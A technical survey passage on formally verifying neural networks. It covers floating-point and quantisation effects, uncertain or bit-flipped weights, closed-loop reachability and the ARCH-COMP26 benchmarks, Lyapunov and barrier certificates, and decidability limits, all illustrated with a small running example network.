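*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives an example of a bug that floating-point verifiers could catch. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A network that uses SoftSign could therefore violate a monotonicity property that a verifier had proved for exact arithmetic.

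To test existing software verifiers on neural network code, Manino's group built a benchmark of 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each of eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the correct answer on 11% of programs and a wrong answer on 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC, which the group helps to develop, got 162 right and none wrong.

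Network size was the main obstacle to verification. On small networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, and ten of the 16 involved networks with four neurons per layer. No tool solved any of the 35 problems from the neural network verification competition that involved networks that estimate probability densities.

Library functions caused many of the wrong answers. CBMC, for example, treated the result of most of these functions as an arbitrary number, sometimes within a fixed range, so it reported violations that the real functions could never cause. Supplying explicit code for the functions removed most of these errors.

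Progress since then has been uneven. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, the number of wrong answers fell from ten to none, but the number of problems solved also fell, from 231 to 114. The benchmark has at least exposed bugs. An earlier edition revealed a fault in ESBMC that had caused 295 wrong answers.

The translation to C also showed that rounding can remove a violation. For two of the 208 competition problems with known counterexamples, no known counterexample still worked in the C version.

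In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to avoid translating networks between systems. Developers usually train a network in one system, export it to a file and verify a third representation, and each step can change what the network computes. TorchLean defines the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition for training, running and verification. It includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic that matches the floating-point standard bit for bit, including special values such as infinity. George and colleagues proved that the arithmetic model's core operations give the same results as computing exactly and then rounding, as long as the results stay finite.

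TorchLean can run on graphics processors, but Lean can't inspect the code that runs there. George and colleagues therefore explicitly list that code's agreement with the formal definition as an assumption that users must trust or test.

The strictest mode is also extremely slow. One step in refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in the bit-level model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. On 30 digit-classification problems, the bounds Lean computed itself proved six properties, while those proposed by an external program would prove 13. Even those six proofs relied on Lean's fast built-in numbers, which are among the trusted parts.

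### Quantised networks

Developers often change a network deliberately before deployment. Quantisation replaces its weights, and usually the values passed between layers, with small integers, most often 8-bit. This saves memory and time. It also removes the ordering problem, because adding integers is exact unless the sum is too large to store. But the quantised network computes a different function, which may be more or less robust than the original.

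Suppose the running example rounds both inputs to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and calls the output "high" when y is above 0.5. The certified radius in the L2 norm then changes in opposite directions at two inputs:

| Input | Label | Original radius | Quantised radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.25) | high | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| (0.2, 0) | low | 0.05 | 0.175 |

Near both inputs, the original network changes its label at x1 = 0.25. The quantised network changes it at x1 = 0.375, where the rounded value switches between 0.25 and 0.5, so the boundary is now closer to the first input and further from the second.

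Bounding the gap between the two outputs is one way to reuse a proof about the original network. In this example, rounding moves each input by at most 0.125, and the output changes by at most twice as much, so the gap is at most 0.25. If the original output stays above 0.75 throughout a region, the quantised network's answer there must be "high". *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* uses zonotopes to analyse this kind of error.

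A verifier can also analyse the quantised network directly. Cordeiro and colleagues describe methods for doing this with integer programming or with SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. If the network is binarised, so that each weight has only two possible values, a verifier can sometimes turn the whole problem into a logical formula.

Verifying a quantised network directly needn't be harder in principle than verifying one in exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that the problem remains in NP, as in exact arithmetic, when the requirement consists of linear conditions. Requirements about individual bits can be harder to verify. For networks that adjust their quantisation as they run, such requirements raise the problem to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly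 in an enormous amount of time.

### Weights that are slightly wrong

Sometimes the exact weights of the running network are unknown. Radiation can corrupt the memory of aircraft and spacecraft electronics, attackers can flip stored bits, and the components of analogue chips vary from one to the next. The verifier then has to cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs.

In the running example, let each of the six weights be off by up to 1%, independently of the others. The largest output occurs at (1, 1), when the weight of −1 on x2 in h2 shrinks to −0.99 and the other five weights grow to 1.01:

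h1 = 1.01 + 1.01 = 2.02
h2 = 1.01 − 0.99 = 0.02
y = 1.01 × (2.02 + 0.02) = 2.0604

The maximum has risen by 3%, three times the error in any one weight, because errors in the two layers multiply and the x2 terms no longer cancel exactly. Interval arithmetic can handle uncertain weights by multiplying intervals, but here it gives an upper bound of 4.0804, almost twice the true maximum.

Exact answers are much harder to find. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains the difference using networks with no activation functions. With fixed weights, such a network is a single affine formula, which linear programming can verify quickly, but if the weights can vary, the formula contains products of unknowns, such as an output weight times a first-layer weight.

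Wurm proved that deciding whether some allowed choice of weights leads to a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of such problems, called ∃ℝ, contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The result holds even for a single fixed input, which could be checked by running the network once if the weights were known.

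Better manufacturing doesn't make the problem easier, even if the allowed error shrinks as the network grows, for instance to one part in a million for a network of 1,000 weights. However, Wurm's proof relies on weights that are used in two places, as in convolutional layers. The difficulty is unknown for networks without shared weights when the error in each weight has simple limits. It is also unknown when only one weight can be wrong. Like other worst-case results, the theorem doesn't rule out quickly computing a safe but loose bound.

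Random errors don't make exact verification easy either. Some algorithms that are very slow in the worst case, such as the simplex algorithm for linear programming, become fast when a little random noise is added to the problem. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that noise doesn't guarantee this speedup for complete verifiers. As Wurm summarises the result, adding random noise to every weight once, before verification, still leaves problems that no sound and complete verifier can solve quickly on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

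For analogue circuits, engineers usually simulate many randomly varied copies of a design, which takes a long time and can miss bad combinations of variations. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) replaces the simulations with a proof. Polynomial zonotopes keep terms such as e1·e2, which arise whenever an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain value. An ordinary zonotope can't represent these products, so it has to enclose each one in a wider set.

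It can also help to know the smallest weight error that would change a particular answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for this error, which applies the margin check to weights instead of inputs. The formula uses a Lipschitz constant that relates changes in the weights to changes in the output.

In the running example, if only the two output weights can change, the effect on y is easy to bound. At (0.5, −0.25), the hidden units are 0.25 and 0.75, so y changes by at most √(0.25² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.79 times the length of the change in the weights. To bring y down from 1 to the threshold of 0.5, that length must be at least 0.5/0.79 ≈ 0.63. Manufacturing variation of 1% changes the weights by far less, so this answer is safe from such errors in the output layer.

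Flipped bits need a different model, because the resulting error can be large. Suppose the example network stores each weight as an 8-bit integer in units of 1/64, using two's complement, where the leading bit is worth −128. The weight −1 is stored as −64. If its leading bit flips, the stored number becomes 64 and the weight becomes 1. Both hidden units then compute ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output at (1, 1) is 4 instead of 2.

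The example has six weights with eight bits each, so a verifier can check all 48 single flips separately. This one is the worst. A network with a million 8-bit weights has eight million single flips and about 32 trillion pairs of flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) develops verification for such faults.

Designers can also train networks to tolerate inexact weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares two training methods, one that adds random noise to the weights and one that looks for weights that still perform well when changed slightly. The second method worked poorly with large disturbances because its training signal weakened, but varying the size of the disturbance during training improved both methods. The resulting networks were less affected by noise in simulations of analogue hardware. The simulations don't bound the worst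 case, so a designer who needs a guarantee must still verify the trained network over the full range of weights the hardware might produce.

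## Errors that feed back over time

When a network controls a machine, its output affects its later inputs, so even a small error goes round the loop again. Whether the error dies out or grows depends on the whole loop. Suppose x(k) is a machine's deviation from its target at step k. Each step multiplies the deviation by a and adds a new error e of at most 0.01 in size:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + e

If a = 0.9 and the deviation starts at 0, it can't exceed 0.01·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...), so it always stays below 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If a = 1, the errors add up and the deviation can grow by 0.01 per step. If a = 1.1, old errors grow as new ones arrive, so the deviation can pass 1 after 26 steps and keep growing without limit.

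Both cases can occur in one loop. Take a machine whose deviation grows by 10% per step on its own, and let the running example push back, with x1 as the deviation and x2 = 0:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) − 0.1·y + e

When the deviation is positive, y = 2·x(k), so a = 0.9 and the error stays small. When it is negative, y = 0, so a = 1.1 and the error grows without limit. Proofs about the network alone wouldn't reveal this growth, because the network's output is just as continuous, and no steeper, for negative deviations. Adding a second copy of the network that reads −x(k), and subtracting its output from the first's, gives u = 2·x(k), so a = 0.9 everywhere. The rest of this section uses this repaired loop.

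### Following the system step by step

A reachable set contains all states a system can be in after a given time, over all allowed starting states and disturbances. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how to over-approximate it by repeating a one-step calculation:

1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
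2. Bound the controller's output over that set, for example with linear bounds.
3. Bound the states that the physical system can reach under those outputs and disturbances.
4. Use the result as the new starting set and repeat.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step. Real machines also move between the controller's decisions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) covers this motion by holding the controller's output constant between decisions and bounding the whole path.

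Any excess in one computed set feeds into the next, so the computed sets can grow without bound even when the real system is stable. Suppose the repaired loop starts with x between −0.1 and 0.1 and has no disturbance. Then 1.1·x lies within ±0.11 and 0.1·u within ±0.02. Interval arithmetic combines them to ±0.13 because it does not account for u's dependence on x. The true range is ±0.09. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk to 35% of its original width, while the computed range has grown to 14 times its original width.

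Boxes cause a similar problem in two dimensions. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45° around the target. Rotation preserves distances, so the true reachable set never grows. But the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45° has sides √2 times as long as the square's. The next step rotates this larger box, and after ten steps the sides are 32 times their original length. Even if the system moved 10% closer to the target at every step, the box would grow by 27% per step.

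### Sets that can turn and bend

A zonotope can represent a rotated square exactly. Its shared unknowns also record how the controller's output depends on the state. In the repaired loop, if x = 0.1·e1 and u = 0.2·e1, then 1.1·x − 0.1·u = 0.11·e1 − 0.02·e1 = 0.09·e1, which is exact. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) presents a method that preserves these linear dependencies around the whole loop. A tool that analyses the network and the machine separately can lose them when it passes a set from one analysis to the other.

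Most machines and controllers are nonlinear, so their reachable sets have curved edges. Two representations can follow such curves:

- A Taylor model writes the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error.
- A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope with powers and products of the shared unknowns.

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each ReLU with a parabola. For an input z between −2 and 2, one of their formulas gives (z + 2)²/8. The ReLU is never above this curve and at most 0.5 below it, so the uncertainty is half that of an ordinary zonotope, whose band has a height of 1. In the running example the two parabolas add up to

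1 + x1 + x1²/4 + x2²/4

This is at most 2.5, so y ≤ 2.5. The ordinary zonotope gave 3, and the true maximum is 2.

The polynomials gain terms in every layer, so tools have to simplify them, which loses some precision. A Taylor model's error interval also passes through every later step, where it can grow as boxes do. Kochdumper and colleagues note that early tools for ReLU controllers avoided approximation by splitting the set at each unstable neuron. The pieces multiplied so quickly that these tools had to merge them, often into much larger sets.

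### The 2026 ARCH competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual "friendly competition" in closed-loop verification that doesn't rank the tools. The 2026 competition had four tools and twelve benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the machine, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes (flat-sided shapes). The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

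The unicycle benchmark is a simple model of a car with a position, a heading and a speed. Every 0.2 seconds, a network with 500 hidden neurons sets the car's acceleration and rate of turn. A disturbance of at most 0.0001 in size changes the acceleration. The car has ten seconds to reach the goal:

| Quantity | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 9.5 to 9.55 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Second coordinate | −4.5 to −4.45 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
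| Heading | 2.1 to 2.11 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Speed | 1.5 to 1.51 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

Three tools proved that the car reaches the goal, each taking about ten seconds or less to run. In simulations the car reaches the goal only at the last moment, so the bounds still have to be tight after 50 decisions. JuliaReach had to split the starting set into 21 boxes. The disturbance adds little difficulty. If the controller didn't react to it, it could change the speed by at most 0.001 in ten seconds and the distance travelled by at most 0.005, which is a tenth of the width of each starting coordinate's range. JuliaReach treated the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover one that varies during the drive.

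All four tools solved the adaptive cruise control benchmark, in which a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. immrax was the fastest, at 0.12 seconds. Other benchmarks were much harder. The table shows how long the other three tools took to find a proof:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
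| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Pole balanced on a cart | smaller starting set only | no proof | no result reported |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no result reported | no proof |

Most of these failures probably reflect loose bounds rather than bad controllers. The docking spacecraft's motion looks stable in simulations, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the requirement is nonlinear in the system's coordinates. JuliaReach found a proof once it halved the range of starting velocities. The cart's controller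 makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and each one can loosen the bounds. CORA succeeded there only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its original width.

CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor requirement by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and the proof took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to improve scaling by combining this forward analysis with backward analysis, which finds the states that could lead to a given set.

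In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark has two controllers, one trained on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster.

Results also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, while the benchmarks specify decisions at fixed intervals. In the single pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the angle stays within its limits, but immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct, because immrax analyzed a different system from the others.

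### Certificates that cover all time

The cruise control proof covers only five seconds, and adding more steps would extend that period but not remove the limit. A certificate has no such limit, because proving it means checking one step from every state.

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, rather like an energy. It is 0 at the equilibrium, the state where the controller should hold the system, and positive everywhere else. Li and colleagues use this condition for systems that move in steps:

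V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state), for some κ between 0 and 1

V then shrinks towards 0, so the state approaches the equilibrium. In the repaired loop without disturbance, V = |x| satisfies the condition with κ = 0.1. For the system that rotates by 45° and moves 10% closer at each step, the squared distance from the target falls by 19% per step, which proves convergence even though the boxes grow forever.

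The verifier can check the condition only over a limited region, usually a box, and the system must not leave it. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and verify that every state in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V is at least ρ.
- V falls by the required share, and the next state is still in the box.

A system that starts in the box with V below ρ therefore stays in that part of the box and converges to the equilibrium. The proof certifies part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states that lead to the equilibrium. The check is an ordinary verification query about a function that combines the controller, the machine and V, so α,β-CROWN can settle it with branch and bound.

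Disturbances can prevent the system from settling exactly. If a disturbance can add up to ν to V at each step, a similar check guarantees that V stays at or below ρ, provided that ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the repaired loop, ν = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, so the smallest allowed ρ is 0.1. The sum of errors gave the same limit earlier, but only for a starting deviation of 0, whereas this check covers every starting deviation up to 0.1.

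A barrier certificate proves that the system stays safe, but not that it converges. It uses a function h that is at least 0 on a safe set and negative outside it. For a machine that moves continuously, the usual condition is that h never falls faster than α·h, for some positive α. The permitted rate approaches 0 as h does, so h can't become negative. In the repaired loop we can use h = 0.1 − |x|. After each step, h is at least 0.9 times its previous value, even with the worst disturbance. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) defines a robust version that still guarantees safety if the machine's motion differs from the model by a limited amount.

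### The gap at the equilibrium

The classical Lyapunov condition requires V to decrease strictly at every state except the equilibrium. The system doesn't move at the equilibrium, so V doesn't change there, and it decreases only slightly at nearby states. In the repaired loop, V decreases by 0.1·|x|, so a verifier whose bounds are off by 0.000001 can't confirm any decrease when |x| is below 0.00001.

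Splitting into smaller regions doesn't solve this. Suppose x lies between p and q, both positive. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.9·q − p on the change in V, which is negative only if q is less than about 1.11 times p. The regions must therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from the equilibrium. Covering deviations from 0.001 to 1 takes 66 regions, covering the next factor of 1,000 takes about 66 more, and no finite number reaches 0. Solvers that work with a small tolerance also have trouble near the equilibrium. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out that they always report a violation there.

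The usual remedy is to leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of the check. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) justifies this by calling deviations inside the ball "physically insignificant". That is often reasonable, but it changes what the proof establishes. According to *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), the system reaches the ball in finite time and keeps returning to it. It may also keep leaving. For example, suppose the controller in the repaired loop outputs 0 whenever |x| is below 0.001. The deviation then grows by 10% per step until it leaves the ball, shrinks back inside and starts growing again. The system never settles, even though every check outside the ball succeeds.

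For machines that move continuously, Li and colleagues leave out a region where V is below some small level c₁, instead of a ball. V falls at the edge of this region, so a system that enters can't leave. The proof doesn't show that the system converges to the equilibrium itself.

A separate argument can cover the region very close to the equilibrium. Most systems behave there almost like their linear approximation, whose stability is easy to check. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines this argument with a solver check for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal checked the Lyapunov conditions outside a small region around the equilibrium. Inside that region, the proof uses the eigenvalues of the linear approximation, whose real parts determine how fast small deviations grow or shrink. The largest real part was −7.48,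 and a negative value means that the deviations shrink.

The eigenvalues of the linearized system guarantee convergence only within some region around the equilibrium, and that region may be smaller than the one left out of the verification. A complete proof must also bound the difference between the real system and its linearization. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) does this with the mean value theorem, which turns a bound on a function's derivatives into a bound on how much its values can differ between two points.

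The linear approximation doesn't help when, for example, a system moves towards 0 at a speed of x³, because the slope of x³ at 0 is zero. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, covers many such systems. The method divides the fall in V by quantities that vanish at the same rate. In the repaired loop, for example, the fall of 0.1·|x| vanishes at the equilibrium, but its ratio to |x| is 0.1 everywhere else. Liu bounds such a ratio with a formula inside a small ball and with a solver outside it. Together, the two bounds prove convergence to the equilibrium itself.

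### How large the certified regions are

Designers often train a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, search for states that violate the conditions, and retrain on those states before attempting a proof, which may still cover only a small region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, enlarged this region by choosing training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. Their regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume ratios can exaggerate progress in systems with many variables, since a region 7.3 times as wide in each of six dimensions has about 150,000 times the volume. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster with α,β-CROWN than with dReal.

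Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, instead used networks whose output is positive away from the equilibrium by design, so they only had to check that V falls. They then extended the verified box outwards, ring by ring, without retraining. The table shows average certified areas for their best neural design and for a simple quadratic function. The pendulum's two variables are its angle and its rotation speed, and the vehicle's are its distance and angle from a circular path.

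| System | Lyapunov function | Area before extension | Area after extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Neural | 132 | 821 |
| Inverted pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 |
| Path-following vehicle | Neural | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Path-following vehicle | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The neural function did better on the pendulum, but after extension the quadratic one certified more than twice the area for the vehicle. The pendulum is also an easy case, because its motor can produce about eight times the maximum gravitational torque.

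These controllers have only 177 parameters, and training, verification and extension together took a few minutes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli excluded a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from their check and acknowledge that the check doesn't establish convergence to the equilibrium itself. Their proofs also apply to a model that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, whereas a real pendulum moves continuously.

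## Requirements with no tolerance

Proofs usually need some slack because computed bounds are slightly loose. Leaving out a small ball around the equilibrium solved this problem in one case, but the requirement y ≤ 2 in the running example also has no slack. Three arguments, about classifiers, smooth activation functions and equations, lead to the stronger conclusion that some requirements without slack can't be met, or can't be decided by any known method.

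### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

Suppose we require that no input in a region changes its label when it moves by less than ε. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. The region is connected, so we can move from any input to any other without leaving it.
2. The scores are continuous, and the network uses at least two labels in the region.
3. On a path from an input labelled A to one labelled B, A's lead over its best rival starts positive and ends negative.
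4. Where A first loses its lead, the lead is exactly zero, so two labels tie.
5. Inputs as close as we like to that point get different labels, so the requirement fails for every ε.

In the running example, the label is "high" when y is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. Moving the input from (0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0) raises y from 0.4 to 0.6, so the label changes from "low" to "high". The tie, where y equals 0.5, is at (0.25, 0).

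Moving in steps smaller than ε leads to the same conclusion for any classifier, continuous or not (see the section on stating requirements). Continuity also guarantees a tie at every boundary, so the margin shrinks to zero as an input approaches one. The margin can therefore be used to detect that an input is close to a boundary.

The other premises are easier to give up. Real photographs of different classes may lie well apart, so a network can meet a requirement that covers only small balls around them. If the output is a quantity such as a steering angle, it has no label that could change. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) keeps the labels and the whole region, but requires robustness only where the network is confident enough, and looks for the lowest confidence that suffices. In the running example, that confidence is 0.2 for "high" when inputs move by up to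 0.1, because y can fall by at most 0.2 and an input with y above 0.7 stays "high". A variant forbids only particular mistakes, so a perturbed image of a dog may be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

### Buridan's principle

In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport applies similar reasoning to the time a decision takes. The name comes from an old puzzle about an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and lets the ass start at either bale or anywhere between them. An ass that starts at a bale stays there. If the ass's position at time t depends continuously on where it started, then for every t, some starting positions leave it between the bales at time t, even when t is late enough for it to have starved. Lamport concludes that nothing can always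 make a discrete decision from a continuous input within a fixed time.

Lamport rejects the common objection that random vibrations would tip the ass one way or the other, as they tip a ball off a knife edge. He argues that vibrations are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball on the edge as to push it off. The premise that physical systems are continuous is harder to defend. It follows from known mathematics for systems described by reasonable differential equations, but Lamport has no general argument that covers quantum measurement.

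A computer can compare two stored scores in a fixed time because the voltages that represent 0 and 1 lie in separate ranges, so the inputs to the comparison are discrete. The difficulty arises earlier, when a circuit converts a sensor's voltage into a number or registers a signal that can arrive at any moment. Such a circuit can get stuck at a voltage between those ranges, which some parts of the computer read as 0 and others as 1.

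Engineers deal with this by waiting a little longer. Suppose a circuit's state grows by 10% per step, and the circuit settles when the state reaches 1 or −1. If the state starts at a random point between the two, the chance that the circuit is still unsettled after k steps is 1/1.1ᵏ. That is about 1 in 14,000 after 100 steps and 1 in 190 million after 200. The risk never reaches zero, but designers can make it much smaller than the risk of other hardware faults.

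### Letting the network abstain

Another option is to let the network abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. The GloRo networks described earlier meet this definition because they abstain whenever the margin check fails. Running the check at radius ε/2 is enough for global robustness at distance ε.

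In the running example, the slope is at most 2. With a check radius of 0.05, the network labels an input "high" only if y is above 0.6 and "low" only if y is below 0.4. Two inputs with different labels are therefore more than 0.1 apart. The network abstains on 8.75% of the input square.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that the same construction works for any classifier. The system returns the classifier's answer in regions where that answer is proven stable, and abstains everywhere else.

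Lamport rejected this kind of reply as a way around the principle. A driver who stops at a railway crossing when unsure still has to decide whether he is unsure. The network has the same problem, because its answer jumps from "high" to "abstain" at y = 0.6. Under the definition, that jump is not a violation. This is reasonable if abstaining sends a medical scan to a doctor. It is less reasonable if abstaining makes a car brake hard on a motorway, because a tiny change in the input then determines whether the car brakes.

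A network that always abstains is globally robust but useless, so meeting the definition means little unless we also know how often the network answers. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves for two classes that an abstaining classifier can become more robust only by performing worse on unperturbed inputs, regardless of where its designer makes it abstain. The paper also reports the same trade-off in experiments with handwritten digits.

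Letting a classifier decline to answer can be worthwhile. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves a hardness result for classifiers that must always answer, then gives a provably robust classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example but answers "don't know" if that example is too far away.

### Exact questions about smooth networks

Splitting into cases always ends with an exact answer for a ReLU network. This fails for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), because the network no longer has linear pieces. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with the correct answer for every such network. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, they asked whether one could exist, that is, whether the problem is decidable.

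They connected it to a question from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and the words "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether this still holds if statements can also contain the exponential function. When Isac and colleagues published their result, the question had been open since the 1950s. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

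An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks. This direction of the connection is simple, because replacing each sigmoid y = σ(x) with the equation (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ turns a verification query into one of Tarski's statements.

The other direction shows that an exact verifier would solve Tarski's problem. It uses three activation functions: the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and a rarer one called NLReLU, which returns ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For any x between 0 and 1, they combine to give the natural logarithm:

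ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. A query can use the inverse functions by requiring an input at which a neuron outputs x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so queries can also express products. With a further result by Macintyre and Wilkie, that is enough to encode everything in Tarski's problem.

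The theorem's harder direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues left the case without it to future work. So the theorem doesn't show that verifying networks with only sigmoids and tanh is as hard as Tarski's problem. Earlier work had already shown that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. The theorem also concerns real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network has finitely many possible inputs. A computer could in principle try them all, although five 32-bit inputs allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations.

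No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines, which appear in models of pendulums and power grids. The proof relies on sin(πx) being 0 exactly when x is a whole number. This lets formulas with sines express equations about whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. The proof needs variables with an unlimited range, which physical quantities don't have.

### Answers that are correct up to δ

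The reply to all these results is to allow a small error in the question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, proved that an algorithm can always give at least one of two correct answers for any chosen δ above zero:

- The statement is true.
- The statement is false if we make each of its inequalities stricter by δ.

Every variable must have a bounded range, and a computer must be able to evaluate the functions to any desired precision. Such functions include exponentials, sines and the solutions of most differential equations used in engineering. Both answers can be correct, in which case the algorithm may give either.

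The proof uses the signed number that quantitative semantics gives each requirement. For "y ≤ 2.1" in the running example, this is the lowest value of 2.1 − y over the square, which is 0.1. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the number to within δ/4.
2. If the estimate is at least δ/2, the number is positive, so report that the statement is true.
3. Otherwise the number is below δ, so report that the stricter statement is false.

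The first step is possible because the functions are continuous and the algorithm can calculate how fine a grid of inputs it needs. In the running example, y changes by at most twice the largest change in any input. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, every input is within 0.005 of a grid point, so y is within 0.01 of its value there. The largest output at the 40,401 grid points is 2, so y ≤ 2.01 everywhere. Like Parnas's argument, the algorithm needs a known limit on how quickly the output can change, which continuity alone does not provide.

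Grids quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, the same spacing would need about 330 billion points. Practical solvers instead split the region only where the bounds are too loose, as in branch and bound. A companion paper, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), says that such a solver, when searching for counterexamples, should report either that none exists or that one exists after the conditions are loosened by δ. The solver dReal, mentioned in the previous section for Lyapunov functions, was built on this theory.

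The table shows which answers are allowed for three requirements in the running example. "Near-violation" means that some input satisfies the loosened conditions for a counterexample.

| Requirement | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.1 (true) | either answer | proved | proved |
| y ≤ 2 (true) | either answer | either answer | either answer |
| y ≤ 1.9 (false) | near-violation | near-violation | near-violation |

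With a small enough δ, a solver will prove y ≤ 2.1. For y ≤ 2, it can correctly report a near-violation at every δ, because the output at (1, 0) is exactly 2. Splitting on neurons does prove y ≤ 2, but the δ guarantee doesn't require a solver to find a proof. Someone who keeps getting near-violations can't always tell whether a smaller δ would help. Gao and colleagues proved that if no algorithm can decide the exact truth of a class of statements, none can decide which of them have enough slack for a given δ.

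Allowing an error of δ makes verification much easier in theory. With exponentials and sines, searching for a counterexample up to δ is NP-complete, like exact verification of ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues add that a few extra neurons can turn any requirement built from linear conditions into the question of whether one output is at least 0. For example, "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" becomes −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0. Answering that question with an error tolerance is also NP-complete for the usual smooth activations.

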